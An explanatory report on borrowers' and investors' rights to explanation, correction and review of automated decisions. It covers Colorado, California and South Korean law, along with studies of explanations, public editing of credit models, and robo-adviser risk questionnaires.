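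Borrowers' rights over a rental record also depend on how the lender obtained it. If a credit bureau or similar company supplied the record, the borrower can dispute it with that company. If the lender got it directly from her landlord, federal law lets her ask in writing, within 60 days, for the nature of the information, but gives her no equivalent dispute procedure. Rental records can help people with little credit history, but if lenders collect more of their data themselves, the Fair Credit Reporting Act's dispute process will cover less of it.

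### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers lending whenever a system's output affects the decision and is more than a trivial factor in it. Ana's case would still be covered if a clerk glanced at her score and confirmed it, though in Britain that might be enough to take her case outside the law.

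Under Colorado's amended AI law, a lender must give notice that it uses an automated system in credit decisions. If it refuses someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and to explain the customer's rights. On request, it must also name the system, its version and its developer, and give the types, categories and sources of the personal data used. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, writes that banks will have to show customers "all data used by AI to deny a loan". This slightly overstates the requirement, because the lender has to describe the data and explain how to request the data themselves.

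Ana could then have inaccurate data corrected. Many privacy laws exempt banks because the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already regulates financial privacy, but the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor points out that the exemption in Colorado's general privacy law does not apply to the new right to correction. The right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so Ben could not use it to dispute his 0.62.

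Colorado defines what a review involves more exactly than the EU does. The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have the authority to change it. He must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. If Ana sent a letter from the debt collector admitting the mistake, he could not simply repeat her score. He must also be able to understand the main factors behind the score, but the lender need not show him the weights. He might therefore know that the collection counted against Ana but not that she would score 0.85 without it.

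The lender owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could mean very little. Suppose that one in ten refused applicants who ask for a review deserve a loan, and that the lender expects to make 110 on each of them, as it would on Ana. The average review then earns the lender 11. Having a trained employee read a file and a letter would probably cost more than that, so if reviews had to pay for themselves, a lender could decline nearly every request. The right is useful only if the benefit to the applicant also counts in deciding what is commercially reasonable.

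PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that Colorado's Department of Law had adopted rules on when companies can decline a request for human review. The rules also apply the state's law to decisions about existing loans and to debt collection.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have made the notices much more informative than the act does. A company would have to give specific principal reasons, and a reference to its internal policies would not be enough. If it relied on a score, it would have to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. If it relied on an inference, such as a guess about someone's social class from her address and job history, it would have to explain that too. Under the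 draft, Ana would learn that she had scored 0.62 and that the collection was one of the inputs. The American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a letter from a lenders' trade body, notes that the draft also followed California in giving companies ten days to acknowledge a customer's request.

Lenders can send a single notice under the federal credit laws if it also meets Colorado's requirements. They can add a brief statement that says they used an automated system and explains how to exercise the state rights. This is sensible, since two letters about one refusal would mostly confuse people. Lenders therefore have to extend their federal notices, because those do not normally mention a review.

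### Who enforces Colorado's law?

Only the state attorney general can enforce these rights, and the act gives customers no new right to sue. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible, although he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, which is too little staff time to take up many individual refusals.

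The attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but businesses wanted gentler enforcement than that. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, replied that the promise would not bind the attorney general later. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules, or some other grace period. It also wanted "knowing" and "repeated" violations to mean systemic or uncorrected failures and to exclude isolated errors. It is fair to let a company correct an honest mistake, but each wrong refusal can look isolated to the lender that made it, and a pattern becomes visible only if someone collects the complaints. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign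 group, joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules.

Other parts of the act may matter despite its small budget. For at least three years, lenders must keep the records needed to show that they complied, and these may include the version of the system they used. Without that version, nobody can run Ana's application again on the model that refused her. In discrimination cases under state law, courts must divide fault between the developer and the lender according to how much each contributed. The act also voids contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception for developers whose systems a lender used in unintended ways. These two rules reduce the problem of many hands only for discrimination, so they wouldn't help with an error in a single file.

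### California's rules mostly miss credit

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, and as written they give customers more information about the model. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), people can ask how a system processed their information, including the parameters and the resulting output. Businesses must also, with some exceptions, let customers opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. The rules expressly list financial and lending services.

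The rules apply only if the system replaces human decision-making, so a lender can avoid them by having a qualified employee analyse each score and decide. The bigger obstacle is the underlying privacy law's exemption for personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what people provide when they apply for a personal loan. The law also exempts much of the use of credit reports. An ordinary applicant like Ana would therefore gain little from the rules, even though they list lending.

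A self-employed builder who applies for a business loan in California could have a better claim to see the parameters than a consumer borrower, at least for data that did not come from a credit bureau. California exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which protects only people who borrow for personal, family or household purposes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) expects Colorado's rules to influence AI policy more widely because the state's act covers data that California exempts. That makes Colorado the more important of the two states for consumer credit, although its law explicitly protects model weights from disclosure.

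### Recalculation in South Korea

South Korea ties data correction more directly to the score. Since August 2020, Article 36-2 of its Credit Information Use and Protection Act has let people ask credit bureaus and many financial firms whether they used an automated assessment. People can also ask for the result, the main criteria and an outline of the information behind it. They can submit information they think favours them, and ask the firm to correct or delete wrong or outdated information and recalculate the result.

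For Ana, this would be a what-if query whose result could affect whether she gets credit. The bureau or lender would remove the collection, run the same model, and get 0.85 instead of 0.62, without anyone having to judge her character or interpret the weights. The firm can refuse in some circumstances, such as when another law prevents it from complying, and a new score does not oblige anyone to lend.

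The right to submit favourable information looks better suited to Ben. He could send payslips to show that his income had recovered after his illness. But the scorecard has no feature for a recovery, and Article 36-2 does not require the lender to add one. The lender would have to accept his payslips but might then calculate the same score. The right is more useful where a model already has a feature for the new information. South Korean financial apps such as Toss, for example, let people send records of their pension and health insurance payments to credit bureaus in the hope of a higher score. Their use shows that people will volunteer favourable data, but it is poor evidence of how well the right to recalculation works for people whose data are wrong.

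Voluntary submissions can also hurt people who stay silent. Suppose that 100 applicants with short credit histories look identical to a lender, which estimates that each has a 0.80 probability of repaying, just enough to reach its threshold. Half have perfect pension records and a true probability of 0.90, and the rest have a true probability of 0.70. If the first 50 send in their records and the lender re-estimates its model, the lender will find that people who send nothing are riskier and refuse them all, although 35 of the 50 would have repaid. Anyone with a perfect record who sent nothing because they had never heard of the right would also be refused.

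None of these laws gives customers access to the records of other borrowers, and only California's rules let them ask for a model's parameters:

| Rule | Customer's own data | Weights and threshold | Training data | Review of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Principal reasons for a refusal | No | No | No |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | See and dispute the bureau's file | Credit score and main factors only | No | No |
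| Colorado, from January 2027 | Request and correct | Description of the system's role; weights protected | No; the developer describes its categories to the lender | By a person, if commercially reasonable |
| California, from January 2027 | Most consumer credit data exempt | Parameters, where no exemption applies | No | Opt-out or appeal, where no exemption applies |
| South Korea, Article 36-2 | Correct, and add favourable facts | Main criteria | No | Recalculation if the data were wrong or out of date |

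## What happens when customers are shown a credit model, or allowed to change it?

Most of the laws described so far let Ana see her own data but not the lender's model. In a study of 8,860 adults, researchers at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that whether seeing a model's rules helps people contest a refusal depends on what has gone wrong. Other researchers have let members of the public change a credit model's weights and training data.

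### Five applications and four explanations

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, built a small decision tree from the FCA's credit file data to predict missed payments over the next 12 months. They used it to write five imaginary credit card applications:

- A correct approval. The applicant earned £40,000, had no debt collections and used 11% of the credit limit.
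- A correct refusal. The applicant earned about £21,000, had four collections and used 96% of the limit.
- A refusal based on a false entry. The applicant had no collections, but the lender's data showed one.
- A refusal that relied too heavily on one feature. The applicant earned £180,000 and had a single collection, and the tree looked at nothing else.
- A refusal that ignored a relevant feature. The applicant earned £280,000, but the tree looked only at debts and repayments.

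The false entry is almost exactly Ana's case.

UK adults from an online panel judged all five applications in random order. They first read a profile, which they were to treat as true and as their own, and then a message with the lender's decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it, or say they did not know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for each correct answer.

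Each participant got one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random. One group saw all six facts about the applicant, with the source of each and the average for past applicants, but not which facts the decision tree had used. Another group saw only the features the tree had used, with the importance of each and whether it had helped or hurt. A third group got a combined explanation, which gave those same features with their averages and sources. The last group got the combined explanation plus the exact rule, for instance that the lender refuses anyone with more than 0.5 debt collections (that is, one or more) in the past 24 months.

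The table gives the share of correct answers in the group that saw all the data, and the difference from it in percentage points for the other groups:

| Application | Right answer | All the data | Features used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | Accept | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | Accept | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| False entry | Challenge | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
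| Too much weight on one feature | Challenge | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant feature ignored | Challenge | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

The more people learned about how the model worked, the worse they did overall. Nearly everyone caught the false entry whatever they were shown, and explanations that focused on the features the model used helped slightly. But those explanations made people much less likely to object when the fault was in the model itself.

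The last two groups differed only in whether they saw the rule, so comparing them isolates its effect. Seeing the rule led to a drop of 4 points overall, 12 points where the tree relied too heavily on one collection, and 5 points where it ignored a high income.

People did not notice that they were doing worse. Among those who saw all the data, 72% felt confident that they could disagree with a decision they thought wrong, and 62% said they had enough information. In the other groups, confidence was 4 to 6 points higher and satisfaction with the amount of information was 12 to 16 points higher. A lender that chose between these explanations by asking customers whether they liked them would therefore have picked a less effective one.

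The explanations that hindered contesting were more useful for recourse. Belton and colleagues also asked which change to a refused applicant's profile would most likely get the application accepted. The correct answer was fewer debt collections, which 67% of participants who saw all the data chose, compared with 83% to 85% in the other groups. Customers who know which features most affect a model's decisions know what to improve, but they may also take the model's weighting of those features as the truth about creditworthiness.

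### Why did the rule make people worse?

One of two hypotheses that Belton and colleagues offer is that errors are easier to spot when there is less to read. In the false-entry case, the list of features used had one row, the false collection, while the full list had six. This would account for the gain of 2 points, although they warn that the advantage could reverse for a model that uses dozens of features.

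The other hypothesis, *confirmatory information*, is that someone who sees a rule may check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether it is a good rule. The lender had followed its rule when it refused the applicant with £180,000 and one collection, so a participant who checked only that would accept the refusal. This explains the 12-point loss well, since the rule was the only thing that had changed. The researchers did not design the trial to test either hypothesis, so both remain guesses.

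The group that saw all the data did best on the ignored income, perhaps for the simpler reason that its explanation repeated the applicant's income of £280,000 next to the average of £43,166. The other explanations listed only the features the tree had used, so participants who saw them had to remember the income from the profile. In a sense they had better evidence of the fault, since the omission showed that the tree ignored income, but few people notice what is missing from a list. No group saw a full list with the unused facts marked, which might have combined the advantages of both kinds of explanation.

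Participants' reasons support the idea that each kind of explanation suits a different fault. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how many of those who rightly challenged a refusal picked the right reason from a list. For the false entry, 69% did so after seeing all the data and 80% after seeing only the features used. Multiplying these figures by the shares who challenged shows that roughly 64% and 75% of all participants both challenged the refusal and picked the right reason. For the ignored income, the same calculation gives 31% after seeing all the data and 16% after seeing only the features used.

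These lower figures are probably a better guide than the headline scores to what would happen at a real lender. The lender told applicants it would reconsider only if they gave a valid reason, so someone who objects for the wrong reason may be refused again. The figures for over-reliance on one feature are less informative. At most 19% of challengers chose that reason, but most of the others said the algorithm had left out something important, which is nearly the same complaint.

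### How much can the trial tell us?

The trial had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether any of the four explanations was better than none. Belton and colleagues thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge decisions without knowing how the lender had made them. But the explanation with all the data came close to doing that, because it mostly repeated the applicant's profile and did not describe the model. The result can therefore be read as evidence that people judged decisions less well when they were told about the model than when they were left to judge from the applicant's circumstances.

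The mix of cases is a more serious problem. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so a participant who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal without reading it would have scored 80%, about the same as the group that saw the features used and better than both combined groups. About 94% of participants accepted the correct refusal, so they were not simply challenging every refusal. But that case was easy, because the applicant had four debt collections and had almost used up a £400 credit limit. The study did not test whether participants would accept a correct refusal of someone who looked fairly reliable.

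Participants therefore do better in the trial if they are willing to challenge decisions, and an explanation that made them more deferential would score badly even if deferring were usually right in practice. If one refusal in ten were wrong, challenging every refusal would be right 10% of the time, rather than 75% as in the trial. A lender's staff would also have to deal with the mistaken challenges.

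It is also debatable whether two of the refusals were wrong. Only the false entry was an error that participants could check. The applicants were imaginary, so none repaid or defaulted. The researchers looked up common mistakes of machine-learning models and wrote cases in which their tree would probably make them. As Belton and colleagues acknowledge, a lender may choose not to lend to anyone with a recent debt collection, even though most people would expect someone earning £180,000 to pay a credit card bill. A participant who saw that rule and accepted the refusal may have sensibly judged that she was unlikely to change the lender's mind.

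More than nine in ten people in the trial objected to a debt collection that was not theirs. This result is the most reliable and the most relevant to Ana, and it is encouraging. But participants had just read a correct profile, had at most six facts to compare with it, and could challenge the decision with one click. Ana would have to find the entry in a much longer file and then persuade a debt collector. The explanations required by law resemble the ones that work best for her. An American notice gives the principal reasons for a refusal, and the EU's highest court wants customers to understand which of their data a company used. The trial suggests that such explanations will help people find false entries but may discourage them from questioning the model.

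The lender stated in its message that the algorithm did not make decisions alone and only helped staff find risky applications, but just 46% of those who saw all the data correctly identified this role. The figure was 12 percentage points lower among those who saw the rule. The rule's wording may explain the lower figure, because it ended with an instruction to reject the application. In Britain, a customer's right to a human review depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so many customers may not know whether they have that right.

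### Letting people move the weights

People who think a model is wrong might do more if they could change it. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues tried this in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2021), using a logistic regression trained on 700 of a financial firm's loan decisions. The labels recorded whether the firm had accepted each application, not whether the borrower had repaid, so the model learned to predict the firm's decisions. It did this poorly, with an accuracy of 62% averaged over acceptances and refusals, compared with 50% for guessing.

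The model also disadvantaged foreigners more than the firm had. The approval ratio, foreigners' approval rate divided by citizens', was 0.85 in the firm's own decisions and 0.72 in the model's. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination.

Nakao and colleagues gave 388 people, most of them European, 20 minutes to explore the model's decisions on 300 other applications to the firm. Participants could see each feature's weight, compare similar applicants, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and drag bars to suggest different weights. The tool was meant for people without technical knowledge, but about three-quarters of the participants had some experience of programming, AI or statistics.

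About two-thirds of the decisions that participants marked as unfair were approvals, mostly of citizens, whereas refused customers never contest an approval. People who judge strangers' applications seem to behave more like a credit committee, and many participants were checking whether applicants could afford their loans. Such experiments are therefore a doubtful guide to what refused customers would do with a model.

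Of the participants, 230 suggested new weights. When the researchers pooled all the suggestions, the approval ratio for foreigners rose from 0.72 to 0.81, just above the rule of thumb. But when they built a separate model from each person's suggestions, 115 models had a higher ratio than before, averaging 0.91, and 115 had a lower one, averaging 0.63. The pooled ratio rose because the increases were about twice as large as the decreases, not because most people made the model fairer.

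Participants may not have known how their changes affected the ratio. Those who raised it and those who lowered it did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ on other features that affected foreigners indirectly, such as the type of loan and the applicant's credit risk level.

A better ratio also might not help anyone. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 citizens and 43 of 100 foreigners, a ratio of 0.72. It could raise the ratio to 0.81 by refusing seven more citizens and approving no more foreigners. This is a real possibility because participants complained mainly about approvals of citizens.

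The pooling method raises another doubt. Nakao and colleagues averaged the suggestions for each application and applied the average only to that application, keeping the original weights where nobody had suggested a change. A lender that did this would score different applicants with different formulas. In effect, it would be overriding the model for many individual applications rather than improving it.

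### Flipping the labels

Nakao and colleagues did not report how accurate the altered models were. Taka, Nakao and colleagues measured accuracy in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), using a more complex model that adds up the results of many small decision trees. They trained the model on 70,000 past loans with 49 features, and asked 58 people without a background in AI to review its decisions on 1,000 new applications. Participants marked decisions as fair or unfair, and 49 of them also changed feature weights.

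The researchers then added the marked applications to the training data. If a participant had called a decision fair, they kept its label, and if the participant had called it unfair, they flipped the label. They retrained the model and tested it on 30,000 other loans:

| | Original model | Fair and unfair marks | Unfair marks only | Marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 66.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
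| Approval ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Approval ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Each ratio compares the groups with the lowest and highest approval rates. The model became slightly fairer by this measure and slightly less accurate. The largest fall in accuracy amounts to about 490 more mistakes on the 30,000 test loans. The gaps between groups in how often the model approved people who would repay also narrowed, by about 7% on average. The improvements are small, and the approval ratio for age, at 0.47, is still far below 0.8.

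Taka and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's feedback. Feedback from about a quarter of participants lowered the approval ratio for gender, and feedback from most of this group also lowered it for age and marital status. Participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not explain whose feedback had this effect.

Many participants' changes to the weights seem instead to reflect opinions about what a lender should consider when deciding whether someone can afford a loan. More people adjusted car ownership than any other feature, and 39 of them cut its weight, by an average of 63%. People who changed the weight of gender cut it by 73% on average, while those who changed the weight of income roughly quadrupled it. Standard measures of group fairness do not capture such opinions, so a participant could get the model she wanted and still count as having made it less fair.

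The weights also worked differently from those in Ana's scorecard. In this kind of model, a feature's weight affects how likely the training program is to consider that feature when it builds a tree. Quadrupling the weight of income does not add a fixed amount to anyone's score, and its effect is hard to predict.

### Watching the model change

Participants in that study could not see the effects of their feedback, so Taka and colleagues ran another with 66 people, in which the model retrained after each piece of feedback. The screen showed the model's new accuracy and fairness measures, and participants could undo their last change if they disliked the result. The only label they could give a decision was "unfair", and they had 20 minutes to look at 100 applications.

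One might expect people to do better when they can see what they are doing. But when the researchers later pooled everyone's feedback into one model, most of the ratios had become worse:

| | Original model | Unfair marks | Unfair marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Approval ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
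| Approval ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Taka and colleagues write that the results for gender still count as fair because the ratio stayed above 0.8, but in their own figures the ratio was 0.78 once they included the changes to weights. The researchers tested the models on only 1,000 loans, so the loss of accuracy amounts to between 7 and 19 extra mistakes, some of which could be chance. The new model also started out fairer on all three features than the one in the earlier study, so it had less room to improve.

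Whether people made their own models fairer depended on the measure. In the separate models, including participants' weights lowered the approval ratio for age by about 6% on average. Another measure, which compares how often the model rightly or wrongly approves people in different age groups, improved by about 7%. Participants saw both measures on screen but had to decide for themselves which mattered more. Seventeen people complained of too much information or too little time, and 35 said they checked fairness by looking through applications and using their intuition.

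Both papers offer early evidence from short sessions in which no participant's own loan was at stake. They show that people outside the industry can change a credit model without severely harming its performance, which was not obvious beforehand, but they give little reason to expect the changes to improve it.

### Unfair or mistaken?

A participant who marked a refusal as unfair may have meant that the applicant would have repaid, or that the lender should not have considered his marital status even if it predicts default. For someone contesting a decision, this distinction determines what evidence she needs and what the lender should change. Taka and colleagues, however, do not find it very helpful, because they think it prioritizes outcomes over procedures.

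Ana disputes a fact, and she can settle it with a letter from the debt collector, whatever other people think of her refusal. Flipping a label would not help her. If 50 sympathetic people marked her refusal as unfair, the lender would add to its training data a record of someone with a debt collection who "repaid". The model's weight on collections would barely change, the false entry would stay in her file, and the lender would refuse her again.

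The weight of −1.2 that Ben calls too harsh applies to everyone with a collection on their credit record. To raise Ben's score to the 0.80 threshold by changing the training labels, the lender would have to relabel about 176 of the 370 defaults behind that weight as repaid. The model would then estimate Ben's chance of repaying at 0.80, but people like him would still repay 62% of the time. The lender would lose money on such loans and could not tell this from the model's predictions.

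A label is supposed to record what happened. Once a lender mixes in opinions about what should have happened, nobody can use the data to check whether the model is right, including a customer who wants to show that it is wrong. The study with 1,000 applications had no recorded outcomes for them, so the label that the researchers flipped was apparently the model's own prediction, and a "fair" mark trained the model to repeat that prediction.

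A lender that accepts a complaint about fairness has better ways to act on it. If customers persuade it that car ownership should not count, it can remove that feature and retrain the model on the true outcomes. If it wants to lend to more people like Ben, it can lower its approval threshold and accept the cost openly. Either way, it can still use its data to resolve disputes about facts.

### Whose feedback should count?

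People who agree on the facts about a loan can still disagree about whether the decision was fair. Taka and colleagues asked the 66 people in their live study what fairness meant to them. Thirty-one chose treating people the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, 25 chose avoiding disproportionate harm to protected groups, and 9 chose treating similar people similarly. A lender cannot always meet all three definitions at once.

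In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) found even more variety when they asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model as an expert would. Participants chose which features to check for unfairness, how to measure it, and how large a gap between groups to tolerate. They looked well beyond the legally protected features and chose different measures for different features, and some wanted to design their own. The gaps they would tolerate varied, but were generally smaller than experts usually allow. The sample is too small to establish what the public wants, but the results cast doubt on the usual practice of applying a single measure to every feature.

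Averaging everyone's feedback hides these disagreements without resolving them. In the studies by Taka and colleagues, many participants reviewed the same applications, so the pooled training data could contain the same applicant with opposite labels. The result also depends on who takes part. Nakao and colleagues grouped their participants by the cultural characteristics of their countries and pooled each group's suggestions separately. The approval ratio for foreigners ranged from 0.79 to 0.89 across the groups, so some groups' suggestions would have left the model below the 0.8 rule of thumb.

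Some feedback may also be careless or malicious. Taka and colleagues suggest that a lender could ignore people who consistently make a model less fair, or leave out particular pieces of feedback. But the lender would first have to choose a measure of fairness. The public was consulted to avoid leaving that choice to experts, and this kind of filter would return it to them. It could also exclude participants simply because they care more about income than about marital status.

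*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends a different filter, which is to briefly test whether people understand what they are judging before a group gives weight to their opinions. In the study, 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers used a tool that measured bias in an invented system for recommending jobs. Their median score on a test of how the tool worked was 43%. As in the FCA's trial, confidence was a poor guide to competence. Participants' belief that they understood the tool was only weakly related to their score, and much more strongly related to how familiar they already were with fairness measures.

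Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly identified the group the system treated worst. Their test scores did not predict who would succeed, and the best predictor was how long they spent on the task. A test of understanding could therefore exclude people who can spot a problem. It would be more useful for harder tasks, such as choosing between measures, where misreading a number could mislead a discussion. Verheyden and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a high approval ratio is a sign of fairness when it means the opposite. This example seems to be backwards, because by their own definition a high ratio is a sign of fairness. The apparent mistake gives some support to their view that experts need testing too.

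No test of understanding can settle disagreements about values, however. For those, it may be better to let people choose between finished models than to let each person adjust one. Taka and colleagues describe earlier research in which people compared two models' decisions with what had actually happened and picked the model they preferred. This method would suit a lender that has many equally accurate models and no good reason to prefer any of them. Of the 100 such models imagined for Ben's lender, 35 would approve him. Customers' views about which features should matter are a better basis for choosing among the 100 than a random number. The lender would lose little accuracy, and nobody would have to rewrite a label. But the lender would need to ask people it had refused as well as its customers, because the people it refused have the most reason to object.

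## What can clients set in an automated investment service, and what can they dispute?

In the lending experiments, people could change a credit model only because researchers let them. Clients of a robo-adviser routinely set one parameter, their risk tolerance, because the service cannot choose a portfolio without it. If a client complains, the firm can defend itself by saying that the portfolio followed from her own answers.

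### From answers to a portfolio

*Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes a questionnaire used by Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser. The questionnaire asked clients how they would react to a large fall in the market, and whether they cared more about making gains or avoiding losses, or cared about both equally. Wealthfront combined the answers with facts such as the number of years until retirement. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) reports that clients got a risk score from 0.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5, which sorted them into 20 groups.

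Clients choose their answers, but the firm sets the questions, the points and the formula that converts the score into a risk aversion. Suppose a client, Clara, answers five questions worth up to two points each and scores 8 out of 10. Her firm calculates risk aversion as 7 minus half the score, which gives her a 3 and, with the forecasts used earlier, 51% in stocks. If another firm asked the same questions but started from 6 instead of 7, Clara's risk aversion would be 2, and she would have 77% in stocks.

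The answers are also unreliable. Alsabah and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which the same investors completed six standard questionnaires, and the results were only weakly correlated. People also tend to accept more risk in hypothetical situations than in real ones. If Clara had scored one point lower, she would have had 44% in stocks.

Human advisers may be no better at matching portfolios to clients than a questionnaire, which at least makes the portfolio depend on the client's answers. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites a study of Canadian households in which advisers' characteristics explained more of the variation in portfolios than clients' risk tolerance, age or investment horizon did.

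### The firm's half of the formula

The firm sets the return forecast and the variance. Cutting the forecast from 5% to 4% lowers Clara's share in stocks from 51% to 41%. Raising her risk aversion from 3 to 3.75, or the firm's estimate of the standard deviation of stock returns from 18% to just over 20%, would have the same effect. Clara would know about a change in her risk aversion because she would have changed her answers, but if the firm changed its own numbers, she would see only the new portfolio.

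Firms can choose those numbers from a wide range. For their simulations, Alsabah and colleagues used forecasts from reports by Vanguard, a large American investment company, with expected yearly stock returns from 6% to 15%. With a safe return of 2.4% and the same variance and risk aversion as before, the formula would put 37% of Clara's money in stocks at the bottom of that range and all of it at the top.

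If the firm disclosed its forecast and variance, Clara could calculate the risk aversion implied by her portfolio. With a forecast of 4% and a variance of 0.0324, having 41% in stocks implies a risk aversion of 3, which would mean the firm had respected her answers and changed its forecast. If the forecast were still 5%, the same portfolio would imply a risk aversion of about 3.8, and she could ask where that number came from. The forecast and variance are the same for every client, so publishing them would not expose anyone's personal data.

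### How often should a robo-adviser ask?

A client's attitude to risk changes as she gets older, loses a job or inherits money. The firm can learn about these changes by asking her again, but her answers may also reflect recent market performance. Capponi and colleagues modeled this trade-off mathematically.

In the model, a client who has just seen stocks do worse than expected exaggerates her risk aversion, and one who has seen them do better understates it. How far she misstates it depends on the average surprise per month since the firm last asked. Suppose Clara's sensitivity to market moods is 4 on the paper's scale, and stocks return 5.8 percentage points less than expected in one month, a typical swing in the paper's examples. If the firm asks her at the end of that month, she reports a risk aversion of 3.8 instead of 3, and her share in stocks falls to 41%, as if the firm had cut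 its forecast. If the firm waits two more months and stocks perform as expected in both, the average surprise is a third as large, so she reports 3.2 and keeps 48% in stocks.

Waiting therefore dilutes moods, but it also leaves the firm with older information about her life. Capponi and colleagues measure the average error in the client's risk tolerance, which is one divided by her risk aversion. Their approximation, in simpler notation, is:

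**Average error ≈ 0.80 × [*b*(1 − *q*) + *q*√(*b*² + *s*²)]**

Here *b* is the typical error from moods, which is her sensitivity times the monthly standard deviation of stock returns, divided by the square root of the number of months between questions. *s* is the typical size of a change in her risk aversion after a life event, and *q* is the average chance that such an event has happened since the firm last asked. If the chance of a life event is 5% each month and the firm asks every *n* months, *q* is 0.05 × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2.

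With a sensitivity of 4 and *s* = 0.64, which the paper also uses in its examples, the formula gives:

| Months between questions | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 12 | 18% |

The best interval for asking is four months, and asking every month is about as bad as asking once a year. An error of 12% would move Clara's share in stocks by about 6 percentage points. Capponi and colleagues prove that, under their approximation, a single best interval exists whenever clients have both moods and life events. The interval is longer for moodier clients and more volatile markets, and the firm should be in constant contact with a client who has no moods. It is shorter for clients whose lives change often or drastically, and the firm need not contact a client again if their life never changes.

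According to the paper, Wealthfront allowed clients to change their risk score only once a month and encouraged those who tried to change it more than three times in a year to find another manager. Such limits make sense in the model because the firm cannot tell a mood from a real change of mind, so it can reduce the effect of moods only by asking less often. But a client who loses her job in a market crash has both a mood and a real change of mind, and a limit meant to protect her from panic could delay a change she needs. A better rule might let clients update facts about their lives at any time and apply the waiting period only to questions about feelings.

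Alsabah and colleagues propose learning from clients' choices instead of questionnaires. Their robo-adviser sometimes has the client pick a portfolio herself, then uses the formula in reverse to infer her risk aversion. Each choice takes effort, which they value at an hour's pay, or about 0.08% of an average account. Her choices contain random mistakes, so the service averages them. In simulations with monthly decisions, the client chose five times in each of three market conditions, and the service then invested without her input. Within about two years, it did nearly as well as a service given her risk aversion from the start.

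Averaging works here because the simulated mistakes cancel out. The method also makes a dispute harder, because it infers Clara's risk aversion from her behaviour. She can check and correct a questionnaire answer, but the inferred value is an estimate, like Ben's credit score, and she may never have seen it.

A firm might also understand a client's wishes and decide not to follow them. Capponi and colleagues simulated ten years of investing for a client who holds 60% in stocks in normal times. If she cut that share to 42% in recessions, as nervous investors tend to, her average total return was 74%. It was 88% if she kept the share at 60% and 104% if she raised it to 78%. In each case, the worst 1% of outcomes were losses of at least 12% to 13%. These gains depend on the assumption that stocks return more in recessions, 13.7% a year against 8.1% in normal times. Capponi and colleagues suggest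 that firms show clients such figures and encourage them to keep a fixed mix. That seems right, because a firm that quietly ignored a client's stated risk aversion would take away the one parameter she controls.

### Does being able to adjust a model help?

Letting people change an algorithm's output may make them more willing to use it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this with 280 people, who used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. They knew a model was available and that its predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average.

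Some participants had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and ignoring them, and 51.1% used them. Others could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, and 73.9% of them chose the model. A third group saw the predictions and could change them as much as they liked.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed about half the participants graphs of how each feature affected the model's predictions. Of those who had to choose, 63.9% relied on the model after seeing the graphs and 60.2% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed, so the graphs may have helped a little.

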